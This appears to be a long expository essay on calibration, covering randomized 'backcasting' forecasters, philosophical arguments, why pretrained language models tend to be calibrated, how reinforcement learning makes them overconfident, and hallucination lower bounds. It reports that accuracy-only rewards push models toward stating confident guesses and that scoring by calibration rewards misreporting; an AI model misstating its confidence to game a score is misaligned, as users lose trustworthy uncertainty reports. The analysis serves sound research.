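A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can stay close to calibrated by choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has been too low so far and the higher too high. He can always find such a pair, unless some forecast has no error so far, in which case he uses that one. A 0% forecast can never be too high and a 100% forecast can never be too low, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between. If the two errors are the same size, he chooses each forecast half the time. With forecasts 10 percentage points apart, the total error then grows by only 0.05 on average, whether or not it rains, and a finer set of forecasts would make the growth smaller. If the errors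 differ in size, he chooses the forecast with the larger error less often. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it improves the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow.

Randomizing helps only if the rainmaker has to act before she sees the forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that if forecasts "leak" before the event, someone who controls it can again make it happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The guarantee holds for ordinary weather, which does not respond to forecasts, but it could fail for a published forecast of a bank run.

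### Is calibration what beliefs should aim at?

Philosophers have debated whether calibration makes degrees of belief good ones. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, used it to justify the axioms of probability through frequencies, rather than through the usual appeal to bets that are certain to lose. He argued that a judgment is unreasonable if nothing that happens could vindicate it, and took calibration as the standard of vindication. He concluded that a person's probabilities must be potentially calibrated, meaning that we could add imaginary cases, judged in the same way, until the frequencies come as close as we like to the stated probabilities.

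Van Fraassen proved that if a forecaster's probabilities obey the probability axioms, and only then, we can imagine a population of days whose proportions match them as closely as we like. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it rains all day, 30% that it stays dry all day, and 60% that one or the other happens. In any set of days, the share for "one or the other" is the sum of the other two shares, so the errors in the three forecasts must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

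The proof is sound, but the requirement is weak. In Kadane's example, someone who believes that it rains on odd-numbered days meets it whatever the weather. The argument also depends on calibration being the right standard of success, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that scoring people by calibration alone rewards misreporting.

Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on nine days, four of which were rainy, and believes there is a 90% chance of rain on the tenth. If he says 50% again and it rains, his record will be perfectly calibrated, with five rainy days out of ten. His expected calibration error is 0.01 if he says 50%, but 0.068 if he honestly says 90%. His expected Brier score for the tenth day is better if he is honest, with a penalty of 0.09 for saying 90% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

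This is a decisive objection to paying forecasters by their calibration score. It is a weaker objection to van Fraassen's argument, which requires only that calibration be possible. He also recognized that being informative is a separate aim, in tension with calibration. Dawid had noted that this kind of cheating can somewhat improve a forecaster's overall calibration, but doesn't guarantee calibration on other selections of days that an examiner might test.

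In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, as the aim of belief. Unlike calibration, accuracy can be assessed for a single belief, without considering other beliefs that have the same probability. *The calibration question* had already argued that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any one event. Joyce argued that if someone's probabilities violate the axioms of probability, some other set that obeys them is closer to the truth whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain has a total squared error of 0.52 in either case, while giving 50% to each has an error of 0.50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* discusses arguments of this type.

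This argument depends on how we measure distance from the truth. If we use plain distance instead of squared distance, both pairs of probabilities have a total error of 1, and neither is better. Joyce's approach therefore needs a reason to prefer measures like the Brier score. Williams and Pettigrew's theorem provides one by deriving such measures from Ramsey's idea that the best probability that a toadstool is wholesome is the frequency of wholesome toadstools. Frequencies can help justify the choice of an accuracy measure, even if calibration is not the aim of belief.

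Other philosophers have continued to defend a role for calibration. Marc Lange gave it a central place in a 1999 paper on Bayesian updating, and *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (Dunn, 2014) uses it to define reliability. A reliable method for forming all-or-nothing beliefs is one that mostly produces true beliefs, but Dunn argues that for degrees of belief, reliability is different from closeness to the truth. Suppose one person gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin, while another gives 100% to answers that are right 95% of the time. The second person has the better Brier score, 0.05 against 0.25, but only the first person's probabilities match the frequencies. It would be odd to call the first person's method unreliable just because coins are hard to predict.

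In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang develops a related theory based on the grounds for a degree of belief instead of the process that produced it. *What is justified credence?* (2017) argues that Dunn's and Tang's theories agree on which degrees of belief are justified, but that both face a "Connection Problem" because neither explains how justification is connected to anything valuable in a belief.

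The randomizing forecaster is a difficult case for any theory that treats calibration as enough for justification. His method is calibrated in every possible world, yet he may have no evidence about tomorrow's weather. A defender could reply that his forecasts are not really beliefs, since a coin toss would not change how he bets. This seems right, but then the theory needs another condition to separate justified beliefs from numbers that are merely calibrated.

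### Testing for knowledge

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use weather that alternates between rain and dry days to show what a calibration test can miss. The table adds their example of a forecaster who recognizes the pattern but is too cautious:

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
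| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The constant forecast and the perfect one are equally well calibrated, and the cautious forecaster has the worst calibration, although he knows which days will be wet. His forecasts are easy to correct as he makes them. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain after that forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the amount of miscalibration. Here, his 75% forecasts soon become 100% and his 25% forecasts become 0%.

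An examiner could expose the constant forecaster by checking odd and even days separately. But Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe weather that repeats two dry days and then two wet ones forever, and a constant forecast of 50% passes that check too. It fails if the examiner looks only at days that follow two dry days, which are always wet. They also report a theorem that, on any sequence, a forecaster who randomizes can pass every check a computer could carry out. He may start with no knowledge, but he has to learn simple patterns to pass. If odd days are always wet, for example, his forecasts for those days must approach 100%.

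A theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni extends the problem beyond calibration. If a forecaster who states the true probabilities is very likely to pass a test that ends after a fixed number of days, then some random strategy is just as likely to pass it, whatever the weather. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. The Brier score is not an absolute test of knowledge either, because a score of 0.25 is poor for alternating weather but the best possible if a fair coin toss determines each day's weather.

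Comparing forecasters can reveal more. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast a rival makes. It always rains on the days when the perfect forecaster says 100%, but the constant forecaster still says 50% on those days and so fails the test. Foster and Vohra also report that some simple tests are hard to pass without knowledge, because a forecaster who can always pass them must also be able to factor large numbers.

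Good calibration by itself is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart cite the website FiveThirtyEight, whose roughly 108,000 forecasts of 10% came true 9% of the time. They argue that such results are unsurprising because calibration is easy to achieve, though they do not suggest that the site's forecasters consciously balance their errors. Calibrated forecasts are still useful, since people can act on the stated probabilities without adjusting them.

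For a calibrated forecaster, resolution is the variance of the forecasts. In the alternating weather, it is 0 for the constant forecaster and 0.25 for the perfect one. But resolution is calculated from past forecasts and outcomes, so without some assumption about the weather, even a perfect record does not show that the forecaster knows what will happen tomorrow.

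## Which language models are calibrated, and why?

Foster and Hart's forecaster stays calibrated by deliberately balancing his past errors. Pretraining has a similar effect on a language model, although its only objective is to minimize cross-entropy loss. If a model gives some group of outputs too much or too little total probability, correcting this would lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should have few such errors left. Later training with a different objective can bring them back.

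### Miscalibration raises the loss

Kalai and colleagues show this for their single-threshold gap, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Suppose we multiply the probability of every output in A by s, then divide all probabilities by their new total, 1 − p̂(A) + s p̂(A). The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(1 − p̂(A) + s p̂(A)).

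The middle term comes from multiplying the probability of a share p(A) of texts by s, and the last term comes from the division. At s = 1 the slope of L is p̂(A) − p(A), so δ is the size of this slope. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s lowers the loss. For example, suppose a model gives A 90% of its probability, but only 80% of texts belong to A. Setting s to 0.44 lowers A's probability to 80% and reduces the average loss by 0.044, using natural logarithms. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect δ to be small after pretraining for any type of model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling.

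The argument concerns the loss on the whole distribution of texts, not on the training set. A model that has memorized its training texts can have a very low loss on them and still be overconfident about new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident while base language models are not. Developers of classifiers care about how often the top answer is right and often continue training after the log loss on new images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

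The same reasoning works for answers grouped by meaning. Take all the questions on which a model's top answer has confidence m, and let a be the share of them on which that answer is right. If we multiply the probability of every response that gives the top answer by eᵗ and rescale, the average loss on these questions changes by

log(1 − m + m eᵗ) − a t.

The slope at t = 0 is m − a. Because the expression is convex in t, a slope of zero means no value of t can lower the loss. If a model is 70% confident on some questions and right on 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss on those questions by 0.023 on average.

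A model is locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. It is B-confidence-calibrated if it is calibrated for its top answer after a function B has grouped the responses. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for adjustments like the one above, with t chosen separately for each level of confidence. The theorem holds for any way of grouping responses, and the paper extends it to approximately calibrated models and to proper losses other than log loss.

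### What a model must know before it answers

The theorem does not show that training actually produces a model with this property. A language model has no single setting for how often it answers "Paris". It writes one token at a time, so it has to make the adjustment through its next-token probabilities. Each of these must change by a factor proportional to

1 − g + g eᵗ,

where g is the probability that a response continuing with that token will end up giving the top answer. Suppose the model should halve the weight of responses that name Paris, so eᵗ is 0.5. An opening that commits it to Paris has its weight multiplied by 0.5, and one that commits it to Rome keeps its full weight. If the model goes on to name Paris 80% of the time after opening with "It's", the factor for "It's" is 0.6. To make the adjustment, the model must know this 80% before it has written the rest of the answer. It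 must also know its overall confidence m from the start, because t depends on m.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment if the model had these numbers. They do not prove that training would find such a circuit, but assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Błasiok and colleagues partly supported this assumption in 2024 by proving that minimizing the loss over somewhat larger neural networks removes the gains that smaller networks could have made. The link between calibration and local loss optimality is proved, but the claim that base models are calibrated for this reason remains a conjecture.

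The testable form of the conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. A model can do this without being able to identify the correct answer. For example, it may be unable to recall when someone was born but still predict that its guesses will be spread over many dates. The theory therefore predicts calibration for weak models as well as strong ones. It makes no such prediction for models trained with reinforcement learning, which no longer minimizes cross-entropy loss, or for models that reason step by step before answering, since they usually can't predict their answer distribution before they reason.

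### Tests on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations to test these predictions. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, came out between 2023 and 2025, and belonged mostly to the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The evaluations used four question sets. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition-level math problems. TriviaQA has trivia questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a phrase, in a sentence or, for math only, after a written chain of thought.

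With 50 responses to each question, the share of the most common answer is typically within about seven percentage points of its true probability, so sampling error cannot explain large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The results mostly followed the theory:

| Model | Response style | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Phrase or sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident |
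| Post-trained | Phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought, GSM8K | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Overconfident |

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration error had no correlation with accuracy among base models that answered directly, and that even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured calibration using the probabilities of single tokens on multiple-choice questions, while Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning.

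Models are underconfident with chains of thought because their most common final answer on GSM8K is almost always right, even when many of the individual chains go wrong. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains end in the most common answer, which is right on 99% of questions. The model's confidence is 60% and the accuracy of its top answer is 99%, so it counts as underconfident by 39 points. However, 60% is about right for a user who sees only one sampled response, since that response has about a 60% chance of being correct. Base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself is not the cause.

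Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about self-prediction directly. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models from 2024 to predict, without any reasoning, the distribution of final answers that the model would give to GSM8K questions. The models were well calibrated except where the add-on predicted poorly, which happened with chains of thought and with the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, but it covers only 15 combinations of model and response style, all from one model family and one question set.

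The theory strictly applies only to questions drawn from the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is so broad that ordinary trivia and mathematics questions behave as if they were drawn from it. The researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The theory also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Auto-calibration would require the model to be optimal for a much larger family of adjustments, too many for it to learn from data.

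### Drift in long texts

Base models are less well calibrated on long texts, where the entropy of their own writing, H(p̂), drifts above their log loss on human writing, L(p̂). This is another case where training has missed a way to lower the loss. Suppose we raise the probability of every whole text to the power 1 + α and rescale. At α = 0, the slope of the loss is L(p̂) − H(p̂), and its size is the entropy calibration error. The slope is negative here, so a small increase in α would lower the loss. But to make this adjustment one token at a time, the model would have to predict how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each possible next token, which is hard in much the same way as predicting the result of a chain of thought.

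Cao and colleagues measured the drift in base models from four families released in 2023 and 2024, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers then fitted a power law, in which the calibration error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to an exponent:

| Type of text | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
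|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | About −0.2 | About −0.35 |

The predictions come from a simplified model of how errors build up. In this model, a generator is trained on m tokens, and its text becomes incoherent once it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, the probability of producing such a rare token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In prose, α is close to 1, so this probability hardly falls as the training data grow, because more data also add more rare words. In code, α is about 1.5, so the probability falls faster. Three data sets are too few to establish the relationship, and the difference between older and newer families suggests that the choice of training data also matters.

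Scale helps very little with prose. The average exponent for the two kinds of prose was about −0.05, so a model ten times as large has an error only 11% smaller. For code, with an exponent of −0.3, the same increase in size halves the error. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error by a factor of ten would require ten billion times as much data. The finding that small base models are calibrated on short answers is consistent with this, since errors have little room to build up in a short answer.

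Chatbots can still write long, coherent texts because developers reduce the entropy in other ways. They lower the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens from sampling, or train the model to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction training both increased the log loss on human text, so the models became more coherent but covered less of what people write. The largest instruction-trained models had too little entropy.

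In theory, the entropy can be calibrated without increasing the log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time procedure could do this if another model can accurately predict the entropy of the remaining text. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible next token. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead and estimates future entropy only for tokens that could still be chosen. The entropy of the resulting text was close to that of the reference data, and in creative writing and summarization, a language model used as a judge rated it above text from the usual sampling methods.

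### Why post-training makes models overconfident

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. The first was the base model. The second had further training on example conversations, still with cross-entropy loss. The third also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the one that people or other models preferred. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. Post-training therefore does not always damage calibration, and the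 effect seems to depend on whether it uses a proper loss, such as cross-entropy.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is therefore the accuracy of a sampled answer, which is not a proper score and is highest when the model always gives its best guess. If that guess is right on 70% of some type of question, the expected reward is highest when the model gives it a probability of 100%, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest at 70%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states that "nothing in the objective pushes a confident error down".

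Details of the training algorithm can add to this effect. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) studies GRPO, a common method that draws several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the model's confidence in its wrong answers varied widely. During training, it became nearly certain of the tokens it sampled, including those in wrong answers. The paper attributes this partly to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which tends to raise the probabilities of sampled tokens. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes an explanation for training on human preferences, called "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the preferred response and neglects other answers that could be correct.

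### Training that restores calibration

A simple remedy is to have the model state a confidence q with each answer and include a proper score in the reward. A method called RLCR gives a reward of y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating q = p, and then by choosing the answer with the highest p. It therefore has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs:

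| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training for correctness only, the model's calibration error equals its error rate on both HotpotQA (0.37) and other questions (0.46), as it would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell only because the model made fewer mistakes. RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, but much of it remained on other questions.

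Calibration training can also make a model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a supervised method on mathematics problems. The method reduced calibration error from 42.5 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems that the model got right about half the time. But it raised the error from 3.4 to 30.6 points on the much easier GSM8K, although accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%. Overconfidence could account for only about five points of that error because the model was nearly always right, so its stated confidence must have become far too low. The model seems to have learned a level of confidence suited to hard problems and applied it to easy ones.

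Stated confidence can also vary between responses that give the same answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in a Llama model trained with RLCR. Their method trains the model's distribution of answers instead of its stated confidence. The model writes eight responses to each question. In addition to the usual reward for correctness, a correct response earns more if it agrees with the other seven, and a wrong response earns more if it disagrees with them. This is meant to make agreement among the responses a sign that the answer is right.

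The researchers trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on four question sets. They calculated confidence from how much the sampled answers varied in meaning. With the new method, the average calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.26 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.20 to 0.13 for Mistral. Training for correctness alone left the error almost unchanged, or slightly higher. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 19% to 27% with the new method, but to 31% with training for correctness alone.

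The new reward is not a proper score, which may explain some of the remaining error. Suppose both parts of the reward have equal weight and there are many possible wrong answers. If the model's best guess is right with probability a, and it gives that guess with probability q and scatters its other responses, its expected reward is approximately 1 + (2a − 1)q². This is highest at q = 1 if a is above one half and at q = 0 if a is below one half, so the reward favors always giving a guess that is probably right and never giving one that is probably wrong. Agreement between responses then separates good guesses from bad ones, but the level of agreement need not match the chance of being correct.

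Other training aims at what Hu and colleagues call probabilistic calibration, which means matching a distribution the user requests. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models from 2024 and 2025 to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. One method used ordinary cross-entropy loss on numbers drawn from the requested distribution, and the other gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Both reduced the distance between the model's samples and the requested distribution by a median factor of two to four, including for types of distribution that did not appear in training.

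The improvement carried over to requests in ordinary language, such as asking for a random city. The number of different first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability grew 10- to 100-fold. Some models became worse at arithmetic. The success of plain cross-entropy training fits the theory, since the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the examples. But the study does not test whether a model that samples better also estimates more accurately whether its answers are right.

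### Measurements on frontier models in 2026

Recent frontier models are harder to assess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed developers' reports on nine models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports gave calibration results, although OpenAI had published them for GPT-4. Some outside groups measure calibration. Scale AI, for example, publishes a calibration error next to each model's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

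These outside measurements generally use the confidence that a model states in its response, which may be well calibrated even when its token probabilities are not, or the reverse. They therefore don't test the theory about base models directly. Three studies from August to November 2026 asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its confidence on very different tasks:

| Task | Average stated confidence minus success rate |
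|---|---|
| Telling AI-generated portraits from real ones | 0.1 points |
| Answering questions from evidence | 16 points |
| Solving open mathematical conjectures | 51 points |

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models in its June 2026 group were overconfident, by up to 29 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The July group was much better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. A small average gap is weak evidence of calibration, since overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. But the Brier scores also improved, from 0.098 for the best June model to 0.070 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

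In the second study, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. With clean evidence, these answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. When the relevant evidence was buried, they averaged 98.4% confidence and 81.4% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more levels of confidence.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. On August 12, 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They later removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions. By September 1 it had settled nine,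 all with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every conjecture, or the 0.093 by forecasting the actual success rate.

The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician could still have used the forecasts to decide which problems to try first. The results probably exaggerate the model's overconfidence, because it kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or higher, and this favors problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The gap between its forecasts and its success rate might be smaller for a random selection of open problems.

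## Why does a calibrated model state falsehoods about facts missing from its training data?

A language model learns from a finite sample of text, so some facts in the source of that text are missing from its training data. A calibrated model must give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the missing facts have in the source. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so most of this probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem based on this argument in 2024, and Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that answer prompts and can abstain.

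### Estimating what a sample leaves out

Suppose a source states people's birthdays. A sample of ten statements gives Albert Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of three private people once each. The missing mass is the probability that the source's next statement gives a birthday that isn't in the sample.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate this probability, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. In this example it is 3/10, or 30%.

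To see why this works, put the ten statements in random order and ask whether the last one is new compared with the first nine. It is new exactly when its birthday appears only once among the ten. Each statement is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 3/10. Strictly speaking, this estimates the missing mass of a sample of nine, which on average is slightly larger than that of ten. If fact y has probability p(y) and the sample has n items, the two averages are

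expected share of single items = Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹
expected missing mass = Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ,

and they never differ by more than 1/n.

Ten items are too few for a precise estimate. Suppose Einstein accounts for 40% of the source's statements, Curie for 20%, and 1,000 private people for the other 40% in equal shares. The true missing mass after this sample is 39.9%, about ten points above the estimate. Larger samples do much better. A result that Kalai and Vempala take from earlier work guarantees that, for any source, the estimate is off by at most

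1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/η)/n)

with probability at least 1 − η. For a million items and 99% confidence, this is 0.6 percentage points.

The birthdays that appear once indicate how much is missing from the sample. They are in the sample themselves, so a model could memorize the correct birthdays of all three private people. The 30% refers to people whom the sample does not mention at all. The theorems below also use the singleton rate to measure how much the model has not seen, and they do not imply that the model gets the singletons wrong.

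The singleton rate is a share of all training items, including repeats. In the example it is 30%, although three of the five different birthdays, or 60%, appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, the fraction of different entities that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall, because repeats of common items make up a growing share of the data. If the number of facts is unlimited and their frequencies follow the same kind of power law as Cao and colleagues' tokens, ten times as much data cuts the singleton rate by more than half when the exponent α is 1.5, but by only a fifth when α is 1.1.

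The estimate also assumes that the items are independent draws, which is not true of web text. If every page in a collection had an exact copy, no fact would appear only once, and the estimate would be zero even though just as much would be missing. Developers remove duplicates from their training data, which helps with copied pages. But if they went further and kept only one mention of every fact, the singleton rate would be 100%, whatever the true missing mass.

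### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that generates statements without a prompt. They make four assumptions about the world and the training data:

- The source never changes, and each training document is an independent draw from it that contains at most one statement of the kind in question.
- Every statement in the source is true. Any plausible statement that the source never makes counts as false.
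- False statements far outnumber true ones. For every false statement there are at most e⁻ˢ true ones, where s is a large number.
- The training data give no clue as to which unseen statements are true. Each unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source.

The second assumption defines truth by the source of the training data. *Innovation* gives the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, where any statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as false. The fourth assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, is the most important and the most open to dispute.

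Let n be the number of training documents. For any method of training, with probability at least 1 − η over the random choice of facts and training data,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ˢ/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n).

Mis(g, p) is the generative measure of the model's miscalibration, based on groups of statements with similar probabilities. The theorem also applies to miscalibrated models, but its lower bound is weaker for them.

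For 99% confidence, the last two terms are 300e⁻ˢ and about 6.2/√n. Suppose there are a million false statements for every true one, 100 million documents, and a singleton rate of 20%. The two terms are then 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points, so at least 19.9% of a calibrated model's statements must be false.

The proof has three steps:

1. A calibrated model gives each group of statements the same total probability as the source does. It could give unseen statements less than the missing mass only by putting unseen facts in the same groups as facts it has seen. But every unseen statement has the same small expected frequency, so a group can hold much of the missing mass only if it contains a huge number of unseen statements. The seen facts are then a tiny part of the group, and nearly all of its probability goes to unseen statements.
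2. Every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. However the model divides its probability among them, the share that goes to true ones is, on average, at most e⁻ˢ.
3. On average, these two effects together lower the error rate by at most 2e⁻ˢ. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, turns this into a statement that holds with high probability. The division by η comes from this step. The Good–Turing estimate then replaces the missing mass, which adds the last term.

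For example, suppose the missing mass is 30%, and 100 of the 100 million unseen statements are true. A calibrated model assigns about 30% of its probability to unseen statements, and on average a millionth of that goes to true ones. Favoring a few unseen statements would not raise this average, because the training data gives no evidence that any of them is more likely to be true than the others.

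Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose error rate never exceeds the singleton rate, so calibration alone cannot imply a much higher lower bound in general. The model divides a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly among all unseen statements, and the rest evenly among the facts in its training data. After the ten-item sample, it would give 14% to each of the five birthdays it had seen and spread 30% over all other birthday statements. It would be a poor language model, because it would mention Einstein no more often than a private person.

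The theorem also applies separately to each kind of fact. A model may have to make many errors about what people ate for lunch, which someone might post only once, but few about facts that many documents repeat.

For some kinds of fact, such as birthdays, the bound is too weak to be useful. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so e⁻ˢ is 1/364, and at 99% confidence the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. The theorem therefore gives no information about birthdays unless the singleton rate is above 82%. Birthdays also break the regularity assumption slightly, because once a person's birthday is known, the other 364 dates are certainly false.

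### Generating valid answers and recognizing them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues instead compare writing a valid output with deciding whether a given output is valid, which looks easier. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, contains the same theorems with new numbering.

Let 𝓥 be the set of valid outputs and 𝓔 the set of plausible errors. Each test case has a 50% chance of being drawn from the training distribution p, which yields only valid outputs because the data are error-free. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly at random from 𝓔. A classifier sees only the output and must decide whether it is valid.

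Any language model p̂ can serve as such a classifier. It labels an output x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|𝓔|, the probability that each error has after tails. Let err_v be the share of test cases that it labels wrongly, and let err be the model's error rate when it generates outputs itself. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 err_v − |𝓥|/|𝓔| − δ,

where δ is the single-threshold calibration gap, |p̂(A) − p(A)|, and A is the set of outputs with probability above 1/|𝓔|.

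The proof splits the errors at this threshold. Let B be the set of all outputs at or below it. The classifier is wrong about the errors in A and the valid outputs in B. Each side of the coin has a probability of one half, so doubling the misclassification rate gives

2 err_v = |A ∩ 𝓔|/|𝓔| + p(B).

The last term is simply p(B) because p gives no probability to errors. The model's own error rate also has two parts:

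err = p̂(A ∩ 𝓔) + p̂(B ∩ 𝓔).

Compare the two lines term by term.

- Above the threshold, the model gives each error a probability of more than 1/|𝓔|. Therefore p̂(A ∩ 𝓔) ≥ |A ∩ 𝓔|/|𝓔|.
- At or below the threshold, the model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ, since the gap for B is the same size as the gap for A. At most |𝓥| of the outputs in B are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|𝓔|. Errors make up the rest, so p̂(B ∩ 𝓔) ≥ p(B) − δ − |𝓥|/|𝓔|.

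Adding the two inequalities proves the theorem. Calibration matters only in the second, since the first holds for any model.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the theorem's lower bound on its error rate must not be above zero. Suppose this response is valid and makes up 5% of the training text. The model gives it a probability of 100%, so A contains nothing else, and δ is 0.95. The classifier wrongly rejects every other valid output, so 2 err_v is also 0.95. The two cancel, and the bound is at or below zero.

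The bound is also uninformative when valid outputs are about as common as errors. In the earlier example with four true statements and two false ones, |𝓥|/|𝓔| is 2, so the right-hand side can't be positive. The theorem is useful when errors far outnumber valid outputs.

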